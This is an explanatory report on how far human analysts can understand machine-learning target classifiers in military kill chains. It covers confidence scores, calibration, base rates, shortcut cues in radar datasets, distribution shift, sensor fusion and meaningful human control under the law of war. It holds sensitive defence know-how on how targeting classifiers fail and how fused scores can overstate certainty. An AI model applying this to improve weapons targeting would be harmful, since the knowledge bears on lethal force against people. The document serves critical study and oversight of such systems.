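# Can Human Operators Understand Machine-Learning Target Classifiers? Evidence, Remedies and Meaningful Human Control

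## What does a target classifier do, and what is its operator asked to judge?

A target classifier is a computer model that sorts sensor data, such as a patch of drone video or a radar echo, into classes like "tank", "truck" or "civilian car". Engineers make one by machine learning. They collect many examples that people have already labelled and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. Armed forces often use classifiers to propose targets to a person, who then decides what to do about them. This arrangement is usually called aided target recognition.

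Such systems are in daily use. Ukraine's armed forces run a classifier called Avengers inside DELTA, their combat software. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's public explainer, *What is the kill chain*, Avengers identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. The 70% is the share of equipment found and doesn't measure how often Avengers mislabels tractors and buses as military. The American counterpart is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies computer vision to drone footage and other imagery. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) follows the journalist Katrina Manson in dating its arrival in Iraq and Syria to December 2017.

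Commanders want these systems for their speed and the volume they can handle. An operator still has to look at the label and act on it, and may have to answer for the result. How well the operator can understand the label is a question for engineers and psychologists as much as for lawyers and diplomats.

### From sensor to decision

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to an attack the kill chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine lists six steps: find an object, fix its position and confirm its status, track it, choose a means of attack (the step called "target"), engage, and assess the result. Automated recognition mainly speeds up finding and fixing. The ministry says that the manual process from an observer's sighting to opening fire used to take 15 to 20 minutes or longer, and that software can cut the time analysts spend searching imagery for signs of the enemy by up to 90%.

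An invented case shows what happens inside those steps. A drone films a road at the edge of a town, and in the frame a long vehicle stands beside a warehouse. The camera delivers a grid of numbers, and from several kilometres away the vehicle may be only a few dozen pixels long. A detection model scans the grid and marks the regions that probably hold an object. A classification model then takes each marked region and computes a raw score for every class on its list. (Many current models do both jobs in one pass.)

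Raw scores can be any size, so a last step turns them into numbers between 0 and 1. A common method is the softmax function, which raises the constant e to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a vehicle's raw scores are 4.0 for "missile launcher", 1.3 for "truck" and 0.1 for "crane", the only three classes on the list. The exponentials are about 54.6, 3.7 and 1.1, which add up to 59.4, so the shares are 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. The class with the largest share becomes the label, and its share becomes the confidence score. If the vehicle is really a drilling rig, which isn't on the list, softmax still divides a total of 1 among the three listed classes. The 0.92 is calculated only from the model's raw scores, so testing is needed to find out how often labels with such a score are correct.

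Display software then typically drops every detection below some threshold, say 0.5, and puts the rest on a map or video feed, often beside data from other sensors. Shabibi describes Maven's display as a single tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which houses and fuses the various feeds. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) explains that the interface matters because people use it to monitor a system, adjust its settings and, if necessary, override it. Operators have to do this without any information the designers leave off the screen.

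The analyst in the invented case works at such a display. She sees a still image with a box around the vehicle, the words "missile launcher", the number 0.92, a grid reference and the time. She may also be able to replay the video. If she approves the label, it goes on to people who choose a weapon, estimate the harm to bystanders and give the order to attack. If she rejects it, it probably goes no further.

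Her screen does not show the 0.06 score for "truck", or the earlier frames in which the model labelled the same vehicle a crane. It also does not show which part of the image produced the label. She cannot see the training examples, so she cannot tell whether they included the long civilian lorries common in this region. She was also never shown a second launcher two streets away, which scored 0.48.

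Even a correct label identifies only the kind of object, not whose vehicle it is, whether it still works or who is standing behind the warehouse. Burns (2021), in work on warships at the US Naval Postgraduate School, separates classifying an unknown contact from working out its intentions, which the crew must infer from the contact's movements and from intelligence. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, illustrates the same limit in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through of an attack. Algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in a month, and the military lists all twelve as potential targets. One is a disused community centre where the software has found unmarked trucks coming and going.

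Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which produced the walk-through with Airwars, stresses that a real chain combines several kinds of algorithm, each with its own flaws, and that they build on one another. The analyst's 0.92 comes from one of these algorithms and does not reflect errors made by earlier ones.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

What people need to understand about a classifier depends on their role in relation to it. Puscas reports three widely accepted ways to keep control of a weapon with some autonomy: limit the weapon itself (for example, the types of target it may attack), limit where it operates, or keep a person interacting with it during use.

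The analyst belongs to the last group and has its strongest role, since nothing happens until she approves. Writers on the subject call this having a human "in the loop", and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine uses the same words for its rule that a person makes the final decision to engage. In Puscas's terms, a system like the analyst's, which detects an object, names its type and leaves the decision to someone else, contains functions with some autonomy but is not autonomous as such. Much of the diplomatic argument about autonomous weapons is therefore about machines unlike hers, although the questions about understanding also apply to hers.

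A supervisor instead watches while the system selects and engages targets by itself, and can stop it, hence "on the loop". Missile defences can work this way because incoming missiles leave little time for a person to approve each engagement. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, among existing systems with highly automatic features. It recommends a closer look at how much oversight people really have over them. A supervisor has to notice a mistake while the system is already acting on it, which is harder than refusing permission.

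Other operators only set limits before launch. UNIDIR notes that the Harpy, a munition that loiters over a wide area in search of targets, operates without human approval of the specific target. "Sensor-fuzed" weapons similarly strike when their sensors register certain signs of a target. *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by the British campaign group Article 36, explains that the usual case for the lawfulness of such weapons rests on the operator's understanding of how the sensor functions and control over where and for how long it does so. Article 36 held that setting parameters is clearly not enough on its own. An operator who only sets limits never sees how an individual object is labelled and so has no chance to doubt the label, which means that all the operator's understanding has to come before launch.

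In practice these jobs overlap. An analyst with a long queue and ten seconds for each label formally approves each one, but does little more than a supervisor. The person who releases the weapon may know less about the target than anyone. *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes a routine F-16 strike on a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have vetted the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the release area, the bomb's computer suggests the moment, and the pilot presses the switch, typically without seeing the compound. The post argues that control over targeting is spread across many people, so a debate about only the operator and the weapon misses most of it. In the invented case, the analyst may be the last person to look at the vehicle, and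 everyone after her may treat "missile launcher" as settled.

### Three things "understanding" can mean

Holland Michel (2020) writes in *The Black Box, Unlocked* that people commonly want AI to do what they expect of it, and for reasons they can understand. A system can satisfy either wish without the other. Targeting adds a third wish, which concerns the vehicle, not the software.

*Understanding of limits* means knowing the conditions in which a system works, how often it errs and in what ways. Suppose the analyst has read the test reports and knows that the classifier does well over open ground in daylight, but tends to label crane lorries as launchers when something hides the cab. This helps her decide how closely to look, but she still doesn't know why the classifier gave this vehicle this label, or whether the label is wrong.

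*Understanding of an output* means knowing why the system gave this label to this object. Suppose the operator has never seen a test report, but the software highlights a long cylinder on the bed of the vehicle as the part that most affected the score. She now has a sensible reason for the label, but the cylinder may still be a drainage pipe, and she doesn't know whether the classifier is right about such cylinders nine times in ten or half the time.

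*Independent judgement* is a view of what the object is, formed from evidence other than the classifier's label. An analyst who knows nothing about machine learning can form one. She might play back an hour of video and see the crew raise the tube to the vertical next to a command vehicle she recognises from her training, or see workmen roll the pipe into a trench. The video lets her judge the target without learning anything about how the classifier works.

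Conversely, an analyst sometimes knows the classifier's error rates and has a clear explanation of its output, but her only evidence about the vehicle is the same blurred still the classifier was given. She is then badly placed to contradict it. Independent judgement looks the most valuable of these for the decision to attack, because only it bears directly on what is beside the warehouse. It is also the first to suffer when software is used to find targets. In Syria in 2019, by Shabibi's account, Maven flagged a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. People in that position have no prior view of the target, so they must form one quickly or rely on what they know about the classifier.

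### The law, and the demand for meaningful human control

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires warring parties to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at the latter. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also take all feasible precautions to verify that the target is military and to keep civilian harm low, and the attack must stop if the target proves not to be military.

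Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the Red Cross, interprets the duty to verify as demanding but not impossible in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. The law guarantees no result and does not oblige anyone to own the most sophisticated sensors. But a commander must be convinced, on all the information available, that the target is military, and in case of doubt must obtain more information before attacking. Quéguiner holds intelligence services responsible for unreliable information, and decision-makers responsible for wrong decisions made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. An analyst who passes on a label she cannot assess does not fit clearly into either group. Lawyers are still debating how far such a label can be relied on. The first of ten questions in *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), an essay from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre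 for the law of war, is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough control over the use of force to judge it and to answer for it. The group Article 36 coined the phrase and used it in April 2013 to criticize a British doctrine note. According to the note, an unmanned aircraft that fired on the basis of its own sensors could be entirely legal, provided its control system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 then briefed delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum for such questions, for their meeting in November 2013. UNIDIR records that many states at the forum's expert meeting in May 2014 welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it. Human Rights Watch (2016) applied the phrase to selecting and engaging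 targets, and defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would do both without such control.

The idea of meaningful human control included understanding from the start. The 2013 paper listed, among the things an operator needs, information on why the system has proposed a particular object as a target. A score of 0.92 alone does not provide this. Article 36 (2016) reasoned that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The group asked for technology whose users can understand how it works, and for information about what kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets and about the surroundings, including the presence of civilians. These demands touch on the system's limits, its individual outputs and the target itself, but Article 36 did not specify how much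 of each would be sufficient, and rival accounts of control have since given different answers. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that the term still has no universally accepted definition. They nonetheless hold that control requires both human understanding of how a system reaches its decisions and a means of intervention that works.

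## Why are learned classifiers hard for people to understand?

Most classifiers that find vehicles in drone video learn from examples, and what they learn is hard to put into words. Programmers can also build a recognition system out of written rules, which are easier to check. One rule might label a vehicle a launcher if it is more than ten metres long, has at least four axles and carries a tube. An analyst who distrusts the result can read the rule, measure the vehicle and find the step that went wrong. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence company Raytheon, gives a documented rule-based system as its example of a model that a person can interpret. Cummings (2026), an engineer and former US Navy pilot, writes in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* that the vast majority of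 AI in weapons still works by rules.

### How training sets the weights

The usual learned classifier is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns pixel values into a raw score for each class. The multiplications use adjustable numbers called weights. ConvNeXt-Small, a mid-sized image network, has about 50 million of them.

The weights start out random or come from a network trained earlier on other images. Training then repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the software runs labelled images through the network and computes a penalty for the mismatch between output and label, commonly minus the natural logarithm of the share that the correct class received. The vehicle in the invented case received 0.92 for "missile launcher" and 0.06 for "truck". If it were a training image, the penalty would be about 0.08 with the label "missile launcher"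 and about 2.8 with the label "truck". The software then works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

People label the training examples, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty for misclassifying them, without anyone defining "missile launcher". Engineers can print out every weight, but the printout doesn't describe features such as tubes or axles that they could compare with a recognition manual. If most of the launchers in the training data stood on concrete, weights that respond to concrete will also reduce the penalty.

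### Features without names

A network turns pixels into scores by computing thousands of intermediate values, which engineers call features. Early features typically respond to edges and patches of texture. Later ones combine these into patterns that often have no name. One feature might take a high value for a mixture of bright edge, diagonal shadow and speckle that is common in pictures of launchers but doesn't match any part of a launcher.

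According to Stramandinoli and colleagues, a key obstacle for operators who are not data scientists is that someone has to map the network's hidden layers onto concepts the operators use. They used a public set of satellite images with 14,700 aircraft marked by hand. The markings support models that predict the number of engines, the type of wing and the number of tail fins, which are the kinds of attributes an analyst would give as reasons. A network trained only to output an aircraft's role (transport, fighter and so on) doesn't have to compute any of these, and if it does compute something close to an engine count, that information may be spread over many features. Explanation methods are meant to relate the network's features to the attributes analysts use.

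In a chapter on deep learning and the law of armed conflict, the legal researcher Hughes writes that it is nearly impossible for people to understand how deep-learning algorithms reach decisions. The degree of difficulty is debatable. Hughes also warns that an algorithm can appear to work as intended when it does not, and radar researchers have documented this problem.

### Accidental cues

In the 1990s the US military released MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. Modern neural networks label about 99% of the standard MSTAR test images correctly.

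Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much of that score comes from the vehicles by removing them. Shaya set the middle of every image to zero, leaving only a frame of bare ground 16 pixels wide, then trained a network on the frames and tested it on new ones. The network named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that the people who collected MSTAR often recorded all the images of one vehicle type against the same background, so a network can identify the type from the ground.

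Specialists have long known about this flaw. According to Shaya, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting the ground in MSTAR images. The standard test does not expose the problem because its images share their backgrounds with the training images. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points out that a network can therefore overfit to the ground and lose little accuracy.

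A network that can identify a vehicle from the ground alone does not necessarily rely on the ground when the vehicle is visible. Shaya's network also reached 98.5% from the vehicle alone, so either source of information is nearly enough. Belloni and colleagues, in an experiment Shaya describes, tested this more directly by removing the ground from images given to a classifier already trained on whole images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, and to 27% when they masked the vehicle instead. Blanked regions are unfamiliar input and may account for some of both drops. Still, removing the ground lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the vehicle, which is hard to explain if the classifier was mainly using the vehicle.

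The problem persists in newer data. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger radar collection, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, partly in response to MSTAR's uniform backgrounds. With the vehicles removed, Shaya's network still scored 63.3% on the collection's standard test, where guessing gives 2.5%. Shaya then tried SARATR-X, a network that its makers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. On whole images, the only comparison many buyers might see, it was about as accurate as a network first trained on ordinary photographs. With the vehicles removed, it scored four to six points higher than that network, although its radar training might have been expected to direct it towards the vehicles.

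### When the field differs from the training data

Background cues work only as long as the background stays the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it processes in use. Shaya trained a network on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil. The network correctly classified 96.8% of new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of images of vehicles among factories, city streets and trees. Blanking out the surroundings raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the background had misled the network, but most of the fall must have had some other cause. Liu and colleagues note that buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle from the radar or add their own echoes to the vehicle's.

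The size of the loss depends heavily on what has changed. Liu and colleagues tested ten classification methods under several kinds of shift and got the following results for one strong network, ConvNeXt.

| What differs between training and test images | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 96.0% |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% |
| Polarization (the orientation of the radar waves) | 83.1% |
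| Angle at which the radar looks down | 43.1% |
| Side of the vehicle that faces the radar | 21.1% |
| Scene, from open ground to town, factory and woodland | 16.5% |

Part of each fall reflects a smaller training set, since the network had about 68,000 training images in the first row and between 18,000 and 28,000 in the others. Training-set size can't explain the gap between polarization and downward angle, however, because both used the same number of images. The task was also fine-grained, so confusing two makes of van counted as an error. A classifier that only has to separate tanks from cars would probably lose less.

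The order of the rows matters more to an operator than the exact values. A person who has learned to recognise a lorry from the front usually recognises it from the side, and would consider a change of radar band more drastic. For this network, the change in viewing angle was by far the more drastic of the two. An analyst who predicts the classifier's failures from her own sense of what is unusual is likely to watch for the wrong things.

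Camera-based detectors show the same pattern. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector on infrared drone images from three collections. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more vehicles, places its boxes accurately and raises few false alarms. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the same collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on a fifth that drones had filmed from much lower down. Because some collections are harder than others, it is more informative to compare scores on the same test images. When the team added real infrared images from the new settings to the training data, the scores on the fourth and fifth collections rose to 67.5 and 52.3, which means the lack of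 local examples had lowered them by about 17 and 27 points.

Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* when they tested detectors on cars in Utah after training them on aerial photographs from elsewhere. The detectors scored between 50 and 71 on a more lenient version of the same measure, although every image had the same resolution. Adding synthetic training images modelled on local photographs raised the best score to about 76.

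Operators will care most about how many of the detections on their screen are false, but few studies report this. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports it for small drones viewed through thermal cameras. On one test set, 3% of detections were false when the training images came from the same collection as the test images, compared with 76% when they came from other collections.

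Armed forces met the problem early. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) quoted General Shanahan of Project Maven as saying that an algorithm in a real location was "flying against a different environment than it was trained on". The location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, and Shanahan considered the first five days of a deployment vital for refining the algorithm. Nordot, citing Bloomberg, later reported that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, while soldiers did so 84% of the time. In snow, Maven's rate fell to 30%. Both reports are dated, and neither describes a test in enough detail to judge. Cummings observes that militaries are not open about such performance problems, which is why the recent measurements come from public research datasets rather than fielded systems.

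### Mistakes a person would not make

Some errors occur on objects that any adult would recognise at once. Cummings takes evidence from self-driving cars, whose makers must report crashes to the US government. In about half of the Californian crashes of 2023 that she analysed, a self-driving car braked hard, apparently for an obstacle that did not exist, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Cummings infers the false obstacle from the pattern of the crash, so she calls these "possible false detections". In clearer cases, Waymo's cars have driven into poles, gates and flooded roads, even though they carry laser range-finders as well as cameras.

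A similar failure occurs when a classifier's training set lacks images of a vehicle from a particular angle. Shaya trained networks on 40 vehicle types and tested them on images taken from a steep downward angle. The training images showed 30 of the types from that angle, but showed the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees shallower. The networks labelled 9% of the test images of those ten types correctly and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30. They labelled the 30 types correctly 69% of the time, so a user would have had some reason to think they worked at that angle. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, although the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence scores. In any case, the networks had no way to answer "unknown".

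How easy a task is for people is an unsafe guide to how reliably a learned classifier will do it. People often assume that a colleague who can tell two models of tank apart can also tell a tank from a gate, but a classifier that can do the first may fail at the second. Similarly, a classifier may misidentify a vehicle that an analyst can easily identify in a sharp, well-lit picture.

### What a confidence score is worth

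The number next to the label might seem to solve this problem, since a low score could warn the analyst of trouble. It can do so only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the share of labels that prove right. In symbols, for every score p:

P(label is correct | score = p) = p

Of all the labels with a score of 0.92, then, 92% should be correct. To check, testers sort labelled test results into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct labels. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

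ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of results in bin b and N is the total. For example, 1,000 results might fall into two bins. In one, 600 labels have an average score of 0.92 and 80% are correct. In the other, 400 labels have an average score of 0.60 and 60% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.072, which looks small even though the scores an operator is most likely to act on are, on average, 12 percentage points too high. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that the result can vary with the choice of bins and is sensitive to small test sets.

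Engineers can correct scores after training. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant before the softmax step. Engineers choose the constant that best fits a set of labelled images. In the invented case, the vehicle had raw scores of 4.0, 1.3 and 0.1. Dividing them by 2 lowers the score for "missile launcher" from 0.92 to 0.71 but doesn't change the label. Whether the analyst sees 0.92 or 0.71 therefore depends on an earlier adjustment based on images she has never seen.

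The adjustment may no longer work when the classifier is used in a new place. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse when new data differ from the training data, even where the classifier keeps some of its accuracy. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes the same weakness when only the inputs change, for example because of different lighting, and the relation between image and correct label stays the same.

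Better methods do improve calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight image tasks, half of them medical and none involving military targets, and tested them under realistic changes such as a new scanner or a new region. Models adapted from large pre-trained networks were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and combining several models improved calibration further. But methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often worsened it in the original ones, so developers have to choose which conditions to favour.

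### From 0.92 to 10 per cent

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead if launchers are rarer in the field than in the training data. Developers often collect many examples of the class they care about. If half the vehicles in the training data are launchers and the score is calibrated for that mix, launchers outnumber other vehicles by 0.92 to 0.08, or 11.5 to 1, among vehicles with a score of 0.92. Since the two groups are equal in size, a launcher must be 11.5 times as likely as another vehicle to receive this score, a number statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

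If only one in 100 vehicles on the roads around the town is a launcher, the odds that any given one is a launcher are 1 to 99 before the classifier runs. The score multiplies these odds by 11.5, giving 11.5 to 99, or a probability of 11.5/110.5, about 10%.

Counting vehicles makes the result less surprising. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, and 11.5% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles get a score of about 0.92. That makes 11 or 12 launchers and 99 other vehicles, so roughly nine in ten of the vehicles labelled "missile launcher, 0.92" are something else. The score is still useful, because a vehicle with this score is ten times as likely to be a launcher as one picked at random.

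The calculation assumes that only the proportion of launchers among the vehicles has changed since training. Launchers in the field must still look like the training launchers, and the other vehicles must look like the other training vehicles and include the same proportions of trucks and cranes. If the region is full of long civilian lorries that the developers never photographed, the likelihood ratio is probably below 11.5 and the chance below 10%. The chance also depends heavily on the starting figure of one launcher in 100 vehicles. With one in ten it is 56%, and with one in 1,000 it is about 1%. If the drone had followed a known missile unit to the warehouse, one in 100 would be far too low.

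This correction is larger than most that calibration research deals with, and it doesn't require knowing how the network works internally. The analyst needs to know the mix of vehicles the score is based on and have an estimate of the mix in her area, perhaps from intelligence or earlier checked labels, but her screen shows neither.

### What testing can establish

If a correction that large is possible without seeing the weights, perhaps people can learn a classifier's limits without looking inside it at all. This is the most persuasive reply to worries about black boxes, especially for simple or narrow systems. If a classifier only separates large warships from open sea, using one type of sensor at a fixed height, few conditions vary and testers can try most of them. Even Hughes, who opposes deep learning for target recognition in fully autonomous weapons unless it can grasp context and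 be explained, accepts that some very narrow uses could comply with targeting law.

Some failures are also predictable enough to plan for. Shaya found that, with the amount of training data held fixed, average accuracy fell from 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Because a radar operator always knows the angle of an image, Shaya proposes that software compare it with the nearest angle in the training library for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

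Testing can show that a classifier's error rate is probably below a given limit. A classifier that errs once in 100 times has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 independent trials (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049), so 300 trials without a mistake are fair evidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Three hundred radar images of the same truck amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials because, as Shaya warns, images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates.

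Such a ceiling holds only for conditions like those of the test. MSTAR scores looked excellent for two decades because the test data had the same accidental link between vehicle and background as the training data. Shaya's controls, which show a network only the ground or only the vehicle, are easy to run and would have exposed the problem, but a tester would think of them only after suspecting the background. Developers of self-driving cars likewise anticipated only the two rarest of the four kinds of crash that Cummings describes, which made up 17% of the total. They discovered the other two, caused by phantom obstacles and poor reactions to other people's unexpected actions, on real roads. Cummings concludes that developers who test AI weapons only in simulation may never discover such faults, and she calls for physical test ranges. The US government, however, has significantly cut its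 staff for testing AI. An enemy can also change how it covers or parks its launchers after the tests.

With good testing, the analyst would still know how often the label "missile launcher" has been wrong over towns, at this angle and in this season, but not whether it is wrong this time.

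## What can an operator still check once several sensors have been fused?

Another look at the vehicle might show the analyst whether the label is wrong this time, even if test reports cannot. Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors into one picture, track or label. A drone may carry an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radar, and software can add reports from satellites and other aircraft. The analyst still sees one box, one label and one number. What she can check depends on the stage at which the software merged the data and whether it also kept each sensor's data separately.

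### What a second sensor adds

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives three reasons for fusing sensors. Different sensors pick up different aspects of a scene, a fault in one shows up as a mismatch with another, and two weak cues can together provide a strong one. Radar often measures distance well and sideways position less well, while a camera does the reverse, so together they locate a vehicle better than either does alone.

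Different sensors also fail in different conditions. In *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, a review of sensors for self-driving cars, Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025) rate cameras as poor in rain and fog, lidar (a laser range-finder) as poor in fog but good at night, and radar as good in all three. But radar's coarse resolution makes it worse at telling one kind of object from another. Several sensors are also harder for an enemy to fool than one. An inflatable launcher that looks real on an ordinary camera may look wrong on a thermal camera or radar, unless its makers have added a heater and metal reflectors.

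Public measurements of how much fusion improves target identification are scarce. In *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification*, Lemons, Carrington and colleagues (2018) describe the F-35 fighter's fusion software for its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. They list a clearer picture and more confident identification among its benefits, but quantify neither. The 20-to-1 kill ratio they cite from a 2017 exercise reflects the whole aircraft and its pilots. *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026) compared two ways of combining colour and infrared images to spot drones. Blending the images before detection generally worked better, but the study suggests that merging separate detections may be better at night, when the colour camera is useless.

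### Three places to merge the data

Wei and colleagues describe fusion with three operations. E extracts features from data, H turns features into an output such as a label and score, and G merges whatever it receives. The order of the operations determines the level of fusion:

| Level | Calculation for a camera and a radar |
|---|---|
| Raw data | H(E(G(camera, radar))) |
| Learned features | H(G(E(camera), E(radar))) |
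| Separate decisions | G(H(E(camera)), H(E(radar))) |

In raw-data fusion, software aligns the two images and feeds the combination to the network. An operator can inspect the composite and, if the software stores them, the original images. Bad alignment is often visible. *SOMA-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of matched radar and optical images, warns that existing fusion models typically assume perfect alignment, and that without aligned training data their output is prone to ghost outlines and blurred edges. The operator cannot ask for a label based on the camera alone, because the network never computes one. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) points out that a single degraded sensor can also harm the whole output.

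Feature-level fusion keeps the sensors apart for longer. One part of the network computes features from the camera image, another computes features from the radar image, and a later layer merges them. Wei and colleagues call this the most widely used approach. Of the 45 methods in their overview, 21 merge only features, 11 only decisions and 8 only raw data, while 5 mix levels. The analyst can still look at both source images, but there are only unnamed features between those images and the final label. The network again gives no separate label for each sensor.

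With separate decisions, each sensor has its own classifier, and a rule combines the results. If the camera's classifier outputs "missile launcher" and the radar's outputs "truck", an operator can see the conflict and go back to the image behind each label, but only if the display shows both labels. Many designs could show just the merged one. Separate decisions also lose information, because weak evidence in both sensors may not be enough for either classifier to report. The second launcher, which scored 0.48, would never reach the merging step if the software applied its threshold first.

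### Two scores of 0.92

Suppose that the drone's radar has its own classifier, which also labels the vehicle "missile launcher" with a score of 0.92. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the vehicle is a launcher after both scores:

odds after = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂

LR₁ is the camera's likelihood ratio, 11.5. LR₂ is the radar's, worked out only among vehicles that have already received this camera score:

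LR₂ = P(radar score | launcher, camera score) / P(radar score | other vehicle, camera score)

With one launcher per 100 vehicles, the camera alone raised the chance that the vehicle is a launcher to about 10%. If the two classifiers err independently, the radar's ratio is also 11.5, regardless of the camera's score. The odds become 11.5 × 11.5 to 99, or about 132 to 99, which is a probability of 57%.

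In the earlier count of 10,000 vehicles, about 11.5 launchers and 99 other vehicles received the camera score. An independent radar classifier gives its own score of 0.92 to 11.5% of those launchers and 1% of those other vehicles, leaving about 1.3 launchers and one other vehicle with both scores.

If both classifiers respond to the long cylinder on the vehicle's bed, a lorry carrying a steel pipe that scores 0.92 on the camera will also score 0.92 on the radar. Among the vehicles the camera picked out, that radar score is then equally likely for launchers and other vehicles, so LR₂ is 1 and the chance of a launcher stays at about 10%. If the classifiers respond to only some of the same features, the chance falls between the two cases. An LR₂ of 3, for example, gives 26%.

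Software that assumes independence multiplies 11.5 by 11.5 whether or not the sensors are independent. If it also assumes that half the vehicles are launchers, as in the training data, it displays 132/133, or 0.99. The analyst then sees "missile launcher, 0.99, camera and radar" both when the chance of a launcher is 57% and when it is 10%.

Separate test reports, even excellent ones, would not help the operator judge whether the two classifiers make the same errors. In *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, Graf (2026) notes that measuring shared errors takes paired statistics, meaning records of how both sensors did on the same objects. Graf adds that the assumption of independence routinely fails when several machines pool their estimates.

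When fused sources are not independent, the causes are often ordinary. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations, common models of motion and relayed information. In targeting, a headquarters report of a launcher near the warehouse may be based on the label the drone itself sent up an hour earlier, and so only appear to be a second source. Two classifiers may also make the same mistake if all the launchers in their training data stood on concrete.

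The maritime study merges position estimates with a cautious rule called covariance intersection. The rule takes a weighted average of the two estimates' precisions instead of adding them, so two equally precise estimates produce a result no more precise than either. The same approach would take the geometric mean of the launcher's two ratios (√11.5 × √11.5 = 11.5) and leave the chance at 10%. This prevents double counting, but if the radar was independent, it also loses the whole rise to 57%.

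### What a single label leaves out

A merged score can easily hide disagreement between sensors. If the camera's evidence favours a launcher by 11.5 to 1 and the radar's independent evidence counts against one by the same factor, the ratios cancel and the odds stay at 1 to 99. Two sensors that recorded nothing useful would give the same result. An analyst who knew about the conflict would probably want a closer look, because one of the sensors must be badly misleading, but the merged score alone gives her no reason to take one.

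Fusion can also hide the age of the inputs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* lists time alignment and out-of-order measurements among the practical problems of fusion. A vehicle at 40 km/h covers about 110 metres in ten seconds and 13 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the radar image came from a satellite pass 20 minutes ago, it may show a different vehicle beside the same warehouse. An operator cannot tell this from a single time on the display, which is usually that of the latest update. According to Lemons and colleagues, software in the F-35 reviews each track about once a second and directs the sensors to fill gaps in it. The mixture of old and new data can therefore differ from one symbol to the next.

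Even a list of the sensors in use may not fully show where a label came from. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) describes a public challenge in which developers train vehicle classifiers on radar and optical images taken together, then test them on radar images alone. The study itself uses optical images to build a typical profile of each class, which guides the training of the radar network. Such training may well improve a radar classifier, but it may also make its errors more like those of a camera classifier, even though a display would correctly list radar as the only sensor in use.

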